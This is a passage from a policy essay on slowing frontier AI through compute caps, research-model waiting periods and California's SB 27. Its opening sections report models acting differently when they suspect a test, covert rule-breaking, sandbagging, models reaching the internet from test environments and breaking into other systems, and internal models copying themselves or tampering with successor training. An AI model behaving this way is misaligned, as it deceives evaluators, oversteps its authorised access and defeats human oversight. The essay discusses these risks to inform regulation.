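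Recognising a test changes how models behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information from users or secretly breaking rules. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes it is not being tested.

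Later work by the two organisations, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), suggests that training itself can encourage models to do what they think their grader wants. Højmark and colleagues took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided with the grader more often. An assessor who tests only the final model is therefore testing it when this tendency may be strongest.

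Models can also perform below their ability on tests without revealing it, which could make a dangerous model look safe. A company might train its model to do this to avoid restrictions. The AI Futures Project thinks assessors could probably detect such training by fine-tuning the model on the relevant tasks, which tends to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's training records. Both methods require much deeper access than a customer has.

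Tests can also create risks. Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. The security check therefore has to cover the test site as well as where the developer stores the weights.

Evaluations can justify stopping a training run when they find something alarming, but they cannot yet certify that a model is safe. If an evaluation finds nothing alarming, the regulator should therefore let training continue only to the next checkpoint. Before allowing wider use, it should ask for further evidence, such as records from earlier models and proof that the monitoring works when a model tries to evade it.

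### Models that are never released

A company can get much of the benefit of a powerful model without selling it, by having it write code and run experiments for the next one. The worst accidents can also happen during this internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model inside a company might also run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training months before a release test.

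Rules that apply only at release could even make matters worse. A company facing a long review before release has a reason to keep the model in-house and use it for research. The public would then know less about the most capable systems, while those systems sped up the development of even stronger ones.

Current law does a poor job of covering models that stay inside the company that develops them. The duties in the EU's AI Act mostly apply to models that a company places on the European market, so they may not cover a purely internal model. California does somewhat better by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, although the state does not have to approve anything.

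A rule requiring permission for internal use must define when that use begins, because researchers routinely run unfinished models to check how training is going. One workable definition is that internal use begins when a model gets access to the company's code, its computing clusters or the training of another model. Before then, the developer could run the model only in a sealed test environment. Auditors who already log the company's computing jobs could check compliance, because a model doing substantial research would show up as internal inference.

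The AI Futures Project proposes a simpler rule that requires no test. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would often get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it in their work, the reverse of the usual order, and outsiders would have months to find its faults. The rule would also slow development most when AI was improving fastest, because a nine-month-old model would then be furthest behind the newest ones. Auditors would still have to decide which activities count as AI research, as they do in a compute audit.

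## Choosing what to cap and at what level

The nine-month rule limits which models may do AI research. Other caps limit the size of a training run, the share of a company's chips used for research, or the supply of chips. Leicht (2026) observes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that calling for a slower pace is much easier than defending one of the flawed mechanisms for achieving it. Each cap has different flaws and would burden different people.

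| What the cap limits | Proposed number | What the enforcer must know | Who bears most of the cost | Most obvious gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP in one training run | 10^24 or 10^27 | The size of every large run and the location of every large cluster | Developers of the largest models | Better algorithms get more out of the same run |
| Share of compute for capabilities research | At most 15 per cent | How many chips a company has and what each job was for | Leading companies and their investors | Research under a false label or on somebody else's chips |
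| Minimum shares for other uses | 70 per cent for customers, 25 per cent for published safety work | Whether the customers are real and the safety work is public | Leading companies and their investors | Customers who do research on the company's behalf |
| Supply of chips or data centres | No standard figure | Factory output, imports and building permits | Chip makers and everyone who rents computing power | The chips already installed |
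| Age of the models that do AI research | Nine months, or 60 to 90 days | Which model worked on each research job | The company with the best new model | The previous model is often nearly as good |

### A ceiling on each training run

The oldest design caps the FLOP used to train any one model. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted an early treaty of this kind. Its main provision banned developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, later proposed ceilings of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one, which is about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s working as a single system. The second ceiling matters because a developer can partly make up for a smaller model by giving it more computing power to reason with.

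The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is much stricter, and divides training runs into three bands:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, it prohibits training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval, inspectors monitor the run, and only approved training methods are allowed.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

The top band starts below the amount of compute used to train some models that anyone could download in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and they consider a ceiling that is too high far worse than one that is too low.

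Their ceiling fits reasonably well with their exemption for sets of up to 16 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the owner of one exempt set could hardly break the ban alone. But the same chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so inspectors would find the approval rule much harder to enforce than the ban.

A compute cap does not stop researchers from finding better training methods. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They worry about sudden advances as well as steady ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could make a cap ineffective before anyone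 could lower it. They think the research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

This is far more than a moderate slowdown, though people could keep using existing models. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times as high and would allow far more development at first, but it is also meant to keep companies from ever reaching superintelligence on the current path. The Miotti and Wasil treaty could be a slowdown or a ban, depending on the threshold governments agree on.

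A fixed ceiling is poorly suited to a moderate slowdown. It does not constrain a company until its largest training run reaches the ceiling, and then it stops runs from growing any further. To slow development steadily, the ceiling would have to start near the size of the largest current runs and rise on a schedule, more slowly than companies would otherwise have increased their compute.

Even a cap on training runs that rises over time would leave companies free to use the rest of their chips for experiments. Lifland warns that delaying only the training runs lets unused software improvements accumulate, and a rival could steal them before regulators approve the next run. He prefers to slow the research itself.

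### Limits on how a company divides its compute

Dean and Larsen propose that companies spend at most 15 per cent of their compute on capabilities research, starting in January 2027. Companies could use the rest for anything that did not make AI more capable, such as serving more customers, running more classifiers to catch misuse, or doing safety research with no significant benefit to capabilities. Dean and Larsen estimate that this would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by about a year, and want governments to use that year to prepare something more durable.

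There is some evidence that research compute is the right thing to limit. METR attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive also has a reason to buy them more compute. He uses a simple model in which progress depends on both:

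software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. If a company cut its research compute from 64 to 15 per cent of the total and its labour did not change, progress would fall to about 52 per cent of its former rate. That would be a large drop, but much smaller than the cut in compute. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says his main conclusion does not depend on this equation.

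The AI Futures Project had suggested a different arrangement in August, with minimum shares of compute for the uses it wants to encourage. At least 70 per cent would serve outside customers, and at least 25 per cent would go to safety research that the company publishes or to nonprofits that do such research. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capabilities research. The group assumes that discoveries from the safety work would help capabilities about as much as devoting another 5 per cent of compute to capabilities research.

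Publication is meant to spare auditors from deciding which research counts as safety research. A company could still use this compute for capabilities research, but it would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. However, its researchers might avoid testing their ideas on its best models for fear of revealing how those models work, which would make the safety research less useful.

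The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 per cent, small enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it. They would publish all results and all code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask an outside auditor to let them keep more secret in particular cases. If the arrangement produced useful safety work without advancing capabilities much, the government would raise the share towards 25 per cent.

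A company could abuse the customer share by having a customer do research and hand back the results. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on anything their customers produce. This would be a real loss for developers, who learn a great deal from how people use their products.

Dean and Larsen's cap lets a company decide how to use the freed compute, so it could give all of it to paying customers and do no extra safety research. A set of minimum shares rules that out, but it also prevents a company from moving compute from customers to safety.

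*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) suggests that this second restriction could have serious drawbacks. Gan's economic model compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capabilities research, given a limit on the services that customers lose. If development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, taking compute from customers and spending it on safety early reduces the chance to 51 per cent. The best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one further percentage point.

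If Gan is right, governments could get most of the benefit without slowing capabilities. But his result depends on how quickly safety research turns compute into lower risk, which nobody has measured well. If safety research also needs time to study each new generation of models, the case for taking the compute from capabilities research is stronger.

### One million chips under each cap

The company in the earlier example has 1 million H100-equivalents. It uses 64 per cent of them, or 640,000, for capabilities research, and 70,000 are idle. It uses the other 290,000 to serve customers, monitor for misuse and do other research. A 15 per cent cap would cut capabilities research to 150,000 chips, freeing 490,000. If the idle share stayed the same, the chips for everything else would increase from 290,000 to 780,000.

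As before, one H100 completes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. The table shows the largest training run the company could complete in that time if it used every chip available for capabilities research on that one run.

| Rule | Chips available for capabilities research | Largest run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 640,000 | 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| At most 15 per cent for capabilities research | 150,000 | 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
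| 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety | 50,000 | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Ceiling of 10^27 FLOP per run | 640,000 | 10^27 FLOP |
| Ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per run, without a research ban | 640,000 | 10^24 FLOP |
| No new chips | 640,000 | 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Nine-month or 60-day wait for new models | 640,000 | 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP |

The 15 per cent cap still allows a run five times as large as the 10^26 FLOP at which California's duties begin, if the company uses all 150,000 of its research chips. In practice it would keep many of them for experiments. A run on a third of the chips would use 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

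Ceilings on single runs, by contrast, don't limit how many runs a company can do. Under Aguirre's limit, the company could complete two runs of 10^27 FLOP at once. Under the lower ceiling, it could complete about 2,200 runs of 10^24 FLOP. That would allow a very large programme of experiments, which shows why Scher and colleagues want to ban the research too.

A law would also have to specify the period over which an auditor calculates the share. If the 15 per cent limit were an annual average, the company could put all 1 million chips into one training run for 55 days and do no capabilities research for the rest of the year. That run would reach 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, almost as much as with no cap. The limit should therefore apply to each two-week reporting period.

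Idle chips cause another problem. Shares of 70, 25 and 5 per cent add up to 100, so a company with 7 per cent of its chips idle could not meet both minimums even if it gave up all capabilities research. To avoid this, the shares would have to apply only to working chips. But then the company could lower its obligations by switching chips off, unless auditors checked why they were idle.

The law must also specify how to count work for customers that feeds back into training. Dean and Larsen propose counting it towards capabilities. If such work took up 20,000 chips, a company at the 15 per cent limit would have only 130,000 left for its own research, so it would probably stop training on most customer data.

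### Limits on the supply of chips

Governments could instead limit how many chips factories make or how many data centres companies build. The AI Futures Project lists compute supply as a possible target and mentions the Defense Production Act, an American law that lets the president direct industry, but does not recommend a figure.

A supply limit would be the easiest cap to check, since chip factories and large data centres are hard to hide. It would also be the least precise, because hospitals and software companies would compete with AI developers for the same chips, and prices would rise for all of them. A developer could respond by moving chips from serving customers to research, which is the opposite of what a moderate slowdown is meant to achieve.

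It also wouldn't have much effect at first, because the company in the example would keep its 1 million chips and could train the same model as before. The effect would come later, as the company missed out on new chips. If its stock only doubled in two years instead of growing tenfold, as the world's stock is forecast to do, it would have 2 million chips rather than 10 million.

At the extreme, governments could dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues considered this because a country that keeps its chips could leave an agreement and resume training quickly, whereas one without chips or factories might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected the idea to preserve the safe uses of AI. If losing those uses is too great a sacrifice even for advocates of a ban lasting decades, it isn't justified for a moderate slowdown.

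A limit on chip supply makes more sense alongside a percentage cap, because such a cap lets research grow with a company's total stock of chips. If that stock grew tenfold in two years, a company held to 15 per cent would be back to 640,000 chips on capabilities research after about 15 months. A regulator could prevent this by limiting the growth in supply, lowering the percentage each year or setting the cap as a number of H100-equivalents.

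### Limits on the models that do the research

Under both the nine-month rule and the "speed limit" that Amodei proposed in November, a new model has to wait before it can help build its successors. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation without people directing or understanding the work. He recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has started with 14 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company has also moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and will delay it further if its safety and security work is not ready.

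The wait would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. Anthropic's own version lets staff use a new model for safety and security work immediately. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei calls the company's measures experiments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a permanent promise.

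The main weakness of a waiting period is that research continues with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) A longer wait widens this gap, and nine months is about 19 times as long as Anthropic's 14 days.

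Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude once full self-improvement begins, and six such waits would total only 12 weeks. His criticism of the number is fair, but a short trial can still show whether the company can keep its own researchers from using a new model. This defense of a short wait would be more convincing if Anthropic published a schedule for lengthening it. So far the company has said only that it may lengthen the wait.

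Regulators could also fix the capability of the models that do research at a set level, whatever the models' age. Lifland and Dean (2026, posting as elifland and romeo) call this a freeze in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, and use "lag" for a wait of a set number of months. A lag only delays improvements in the AI that does the research, while a freeze keeps that AI at the same level until somebody changes the rule. A freeze is therefore stricter in the long run, and it also needs a reliable way to measure capability.

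The AI Futures Project judges a cap on research compute to be about as good as a lag or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. In August it had recommended choosing between minimum shares and a limit on the models used for research. Combining the measures makes sense because a compute cap takes effect at once, while a lag matters most when AI is doing most of the research and improving quickly. But auditors would need to know what each research job was for and which model worked on it.

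Exceptions make enforcement harder. The AI Futures Project would ideally let companies use new models for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exceptions if companies abused them. One solution is to allow safety research only within the share of compute whose results a company must publish. Any other research that used a new model would then be a violation, so auditors would not have to judge its purpose.

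### Who has to comply

A ceiling on training runs has to cover every developer, since any developer that exceeded it could produce a forbidden model. A limit on how companies divide their compute can exempt all but the largest developers. This is a great advantage for a moderate slowdown, because a university that spends all its few hundred chips on research won't overtake the leading companies.

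California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026. From April 2027, the bill would cap the share of compute that the largest developers spend on frontier research and delay their use of new models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* that it does not yet give a number for either limit.

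The bill covers a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research, including salaries, in the past 12 months. This test excludes universities, companies that only build products on other people's models, and most start-ups. It is much better than a test based on compute alone, which could cover a public laboratory that trained one large model for weather or biology.

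A serious flaw in the bill, however, is that both limits apply only to models above 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues fear that companies would do their research with smaller models instead. Better algorithms may already allow a new model just below the threshold to outperform the older, larger model that a lag of several months would permit. The company in the example could train about 220 models of 10^25 FLOP at once with its 640,000 research chips. The threshold also affects who has to comply, because only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion.

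Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models. A regulator could do this by exempting small companies but not small models. A start-up could then still train what it liked, while a company already above the spending limit would have to count all of its research.

Start-ups could still provide a way around the rules. They could use a leading company's newest model for AI research, with no lag and without adding to that company's compute total, and the company might later obtain the results. The rule against buying outside data would help, but a leading company could also buy the start-up. When a covered company acquires research, a regulator could add the compute spent on that research over the previous year to the company's total.

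Exemptions for science raise a different problem, because specialised systems can be hard to tell from general ones. Scher and colleagues would protect narrow applications such as self-driving cars, which an inspector can usually recognise from the training data and the tasks the model performs. A coding assistant is much harder to classify because writing software is useful in nearly every kind of AI research. A moderate slowdown could avoid most disputes over classification by exempting small developers and leaving large ones to fit their scientific work into the uncapped share.

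### Changing the number

Any threshold governments choose will probably be wrong, because they don't know how dangerous the next generation of models will be or how much companies can achieve with less compute. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would let an executive council change the FLOP thresholds. The council would initially be made up of the United States and China, and kept small so that it could act quickly. In California, SB 27 would let the state's emergency services office limit the rate of AI progress in other ways from July 2027, or require that a minimum share of compute be used for safety.

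The AI Futures Project proposes adjusting the shares according to what models can do. Auditors would test a company's internal models on many benchmarks and combine the results into one score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. If capabilities still rose too quickly, the government would tighten the limits. Some of the tests should remain private, because a company that knew exactly what the regulator measured could improve its models in ways the tests didn't cover.

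Governments could also announce in advance what will happen at a given score. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on this index, and more at higher scores. ptd rates GPT-6 Astra at 169 and assumes, very roughly, that every 5 points double the danger. On that assumption, models would be more than 100 times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra by the time the 25 per cent rule took full effect. ptd admits that the demand is too weak but defends it as a precedent. A better schedule would begin near the present score with a small share and increase it every few points.

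Frequent changes make planning harder for companies, which order chips and schedule training runs months or years ahead. It would help to separate routine changes, which a regulator could announce six months in advance, from emergency ones, which would take effect at once and expire unless renewed. Tightening a limit should also be easier than relaxing it, because a cap that is too strict delays some benefits, but a government may not be able to undo the damage from one that is too loose.

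The regulator needs to choose the unit of measurement as carefully as the level of the cap. SB 27 measures computing power in operations and lets each developer choose its own method of counting. Lifland and colleagues expect developers to count operations and assign chips to tasks in whatever way makes their research share look smallest. A company with many kinds of chips would have the most ways to do this. The regulator should therefore set the conversion ratios itself and apply any change to every company on the same day.

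### Whether caps entrench the leaders

Critics object that caps would protect the companies already in front. In June 2026 Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, accused Anthropic of using its top model for its own frontier research while trying to stop others from doing the same. He warned that this advances the frontier and increases the imbalance of power (quoted in Willison, 2026). Howard does not want to slow self-improvement and would rather open it up to as many people as possible. But he adds that a company that has the best model and wants a slowdown should make sure it cannot use that model itself.

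The objection is strongest against a low ceiling on training runs. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, people could keep using existing models, including many trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, but no newcomer could train one with that much compute. The companies that owned the best models would face no new competitors. Newcomers could still build products on large models that anyone can download, which would reduce the effect without removing it.

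A supply limit also favours the leading companies, because they can outbid smaller ones for the limited number of chips available. A regulator could reserve some of the supply for smaller buyers, but it would have to decide which of them should get it.

The objection applies much less to limits on shares. Suppose the company with 1 million chips has a rival with 100,000, and both spend 64 per cent on capabilities research. The leader then has ten times as many research chips. If the 15 per cent cap applies to both, the ratio is still ten to one. If the rival is small enough to be exempt, it keeps 64,000 research chips against the leader's 150,000, and the ratio falls to 2.3 to one.

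A waiting period comes closest to meeting Howard's condition, because it applies to whoever has the best new model. If it covers only internal use, customers can use the model for AI research before the company's own staff can. Amodei's proposal therefore holds back a leader more than a follower, if the wait is long enough to matter.

The exemptions that answer the objection can also weaken the slowdown. In the example, the rival needs only about 2.3 times its current number of chips to match the leader's research compute. If it could do so without coming under the cap, the frontier would move to a company that nobody was auditing. The rule should therefore cover a company as soon as its research compute approaches what the largest covered developer may use, even if it spends less than $1 billion a year.

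## How much time a cap would buy and how it wears off

A cap is useful only if it delays dangerous capabilities for long enough. Dean and Larsen's rough estimate is that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating progress in which AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover.

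How long a cap would delay AI development depends on how much progress relies on compute, which researchers still dispute. The cap's effect would fade as algorithms improved and companies bought more chips.

### What a cap cuts

AI progress depends on training compute, experiment compute and research labour, which comes from people and increasingly from AI agents. A ceiling on single training runs limits only training compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay from June 2026, cites an estimate that final training runs take about 10 per cent of the compute companies spend on research and development. That figure comes from one company in one year. If it is typical, a ceiling would leave most of the compute free for finding better algorithms. A share cap also covers experiments and the chips that run AI agents, but it doesn't restrict human researchers,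 published ideas or the models a company already has.

A capped company could also give training runs a larger share of its compute, leaving less for experiments. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies can use this tactic to enlarge their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two, even if their total compute grows more slowly. Under a 15 per cent cap, it might let a company release its next model nearly on time. The slowdown would then appear in later models, because the company would have run fewer experiments.

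### What the estimate depends on

A simple calculation shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose the research that remains before an intelligence explosion would take *T* months at full speed, and that under the cap it proceeds at a fraction *s* of that speed:

delay = *T* × (1/*s* − 1)

If the pace is proportional to research compute raised to an exponent *e*, a cut from 64 to 15 per cent gives *s* = (15/64)^*e*. Nobody knows the exponent well. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in compute would slow them by 40 per cent, which implies an exponent of 0.22. The equation that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic uses an exponent of 0.45. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) suggests that a company with 3.5 times a rival's compute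 might do research 1.9 times as fast, which implies 0.51.

| Basis for the exponent | Exponent | Pace under the cap | Delay if 6 months remain | Delay if 12 months remain | Delay if 24 months remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' guesses | 0.22 | 72% | 2 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| Tadepalli's equation | 0.45 | 52% | 6 months | 11 months | 22 months |
| Parrack's comparison | 0.51 | 48% | 7 months | 13 months | 26 months |
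| AI agents do all the labour on capped chips | 1 | 23% | 20 months | 39 months | 78 months |

These figures leave out growth in compute and any cheating. Based on them, a one-year delay seems a reasonable estimate if about a year of full-speed research remains when the cap begins. The last row describes a company whose researchers are all AI agents. The agents need chips too, so the cap reduces both labour and experiments. A cap would slow research more as AI took over the work, unless the agents also needed much less computing power to run.

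The start date matters as much as the exponent. Lifland and colleagues' median forecasts for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers all fall in 2027, the earliest in May. If those forecasts are right, the cap in California's SB 27, which would begin in April 2027, might come too late to do much. They think the bill's two limits together might buy, "quite optimistically, a year or so".

Forecasts of this kind can also shift by more than the delay they are meant to measure. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous version had, mainly because of a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before fully automating it.

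Gould and Bostock used the group's latest model to test Amodei's waiting period. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. If Dean and Larsen are right, their cap would delay it by roughly three times as much as the 60-day wait would.

### Whether AI researchers can make up for missing chips

Economists describe the relationship between compute and labour with a production function. A common version, with equal weights for the two inputs, is:

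pace = [½ × compute^*ρ* + ½ × labour^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

The parameter *ρ* measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If *ρ* is above zero, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below zero, compute is a bottleneck, and the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/*ρ*) times the available compute, however many researchers a company adds.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains how Epoch AI used this function to argue that an intelligence explosion without new chips would soon stall. In American manufacturing, *ρ* is about −0.4. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make progress only about six times as fast as today. Estimates of *ρ* from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

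The table below uses the function to show what happens when a cap cuts research compute from 64 to 15 per cent, starting with the same amount of labour in each case. It also gives the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*). Inputs with an elasticity above 1 replace each other easily.

| *ρ* | Elasticity | Pace just after the cut | Labour needed to restore the old pace | Fastest possible pace under the cap |
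|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 57% | 2.1 times as much | No limit |
| 0 | 1 | 48% | 4.3 times | No limit |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 46% | 7.8 times | 7.5 times the old pace |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 44% | 48 times | 1.3 times the old pace |
| Far below zero | 0 | 23% | No amount is enough | 23% of the old pace |

For most values of *ρ*, the cap roughly halves the pace at first. The disagreement over *ρ* matters later, when AI supplies much more labour. If *ρ* is −0.4, a capped company could hardly exceed its old pace even with unlimited labour, so the cap would prevent an explosion for as long as research compute stayed that low. If *ρ* is 0.61, doubling the labour would cancel the cap's effect.

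Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from how the companies changed their mix of compute and staff as chips became cheaper relative to wages. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. The companies bought far more compute per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. The cost of such experiments has risen faster than wages, and the resulting elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

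These two results match the top and bottom rows of the table, so the same data support nearly opposite conclusions. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate. The bottom row also applies only if the company's largest models stay the same size. If the cap made them smaller, a near-frontier experiment would need less compute, and the company could run more of them.

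Forethought gives several reasons to expect the bottleneck to be weaker in AI research than in manufacturing. The economic estimates describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, but AI systems doing research could also become smarter and think faster. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. The number of near-frontier experiments that the world has enough computing power to run has fallen over the past decade, and algorithmic progress has not slowed as a result. Forethought's best guess for *ρ* is between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite the bottleneck, software alone could achieve in under a year what would otherwise take 100,000 times as much training compute.

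*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half of the time. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. When applied to OpenAI's compute projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, it predicts that agents that can do a month's work will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

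One of the model's predictions, about how time horizon relates to training compute, held in the two families of open models tested, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This is weak evidence, because two families is a small sample and other theories predict the same pattern. The model also assumes that AI labour will not drive an explosion in AI progress, which has become harder to defend since AI began doing much of the research.

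The newest estimate comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that an intelligence explosion without new chips or staff needs two kinds of progress. AI must learn to do a growing share of research tasks, because otherwise the tasks left to humans would hold back progress. It must also use less computing power on the tasks it can already do, because a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

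For each kind, he calculates a return that has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. The return for efficiency is its yearly growth divided by the growth in research staff, both on a logarithmic scale:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

The return for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold. He ran 200,000 simulations to allow for uncertainty in the inputs, and in 49 per cent of them both returns exceeded 1. He does not treat this as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, because its return is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. At his central estimate, reducing the efficiency return by about 6 per cent would prevent an explosion.

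In this model, the amount of compute affects when an explosion happens but not whether it happens, so a one-off cut could only delay it. However, Tadepalli leaves out the compute used for experiments, which researchers need to find more efficient methods and which a cap would reduce. His result therefore does not settle the dispute.

Evidence from actual progress is mixed too. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, note that Anthropic's measurements of its own models suggested a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A sensible plan would assume that a cap roughly halves the pace of progress at first and that AI labour gradually makes up much of the loss.

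### How better algorithms erode a ceiling on training runs

As algorithms improve, the time until a run at a fixed ceiling matches a run ten times as large today is:

years = log(10) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

Suppose training runs are capped at 10^25 FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a permitted run could match the performance of today's 10^26 FLOP runs in about 25 months. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it would take 12 months. The tenfold rate may be plausible, because doubling the speed of research would turn a threefold yearly gain into a ninefold one.

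Current estimates vary widely. Most of those in the table come from a comparison by Tadepalli, and the 3.5-fold rate comes from Whitfill and colleagues.

| What researchers measured | Yearly gain | Time for 10^25 FLOP to match 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of 231 language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 28 months |
| Time horizons and training compute | 3.5 times | 22 months |
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score, 2024 to 2025 | 3.2 times | 24 months |
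| Innovations that help models of any size, 2012 to 2023 | 1.09 times | More than 25 years |

The third row measures the cost of running a model, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of training one. The rate in the fourth row is much lower because Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli cites, found that most of the gain they could explain came from changes that help more at larger scales. If they are right, a fixed ceiling could last much longer than the usual estimates suggest, since developers would never reach the sizes at which new methods help most. But their data end in 2023, before companies relied so heavily on reinforcement learning, so a regulator should not count on the slowest rate.

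### How new chips erode a share cap

A share cap does not lose force through better algorithms in the same way, because it limits the compute that produces them. It does loosen as the company buys more chips. Suppose the company with 1 million chips increases its stock 2.5-fold a year, again as an illustration. The time it needs to recover from a cut from 64 to 15 per cent is:

log(64/15) ÷ log(2.5) = 1.58 years, or 19 months

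It would then own about 4.3 million chips, and 15 per cent of them would be 640,000, the number it used for capabilities research before the cap.

Growth in chips could slow. Epoch AI models a scenario in which every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds a year to the time needed to obtain it. Applying that delay to the 2.5-fold rate would stretch the 19 months to roughly 27.

The cap still holds the company back after it returns to its old number of research chips. By then it would have 640,000 chips on capabilities research, instead of the 2.7 million it would have had without the cap. Its research compute stays 19 months behind schedule. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that capabilities follow compute, AI progress would eventually run 19 months late as well, but the delay would not keep growing unless the government kept tightening the cap.

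### Gains from inference and further training

A ceiling on training FLOP does little to limit gains from fine-tuning, better tools or longer reasoning. Longer reasoning uses inference compute, which the ceiling does not cover.

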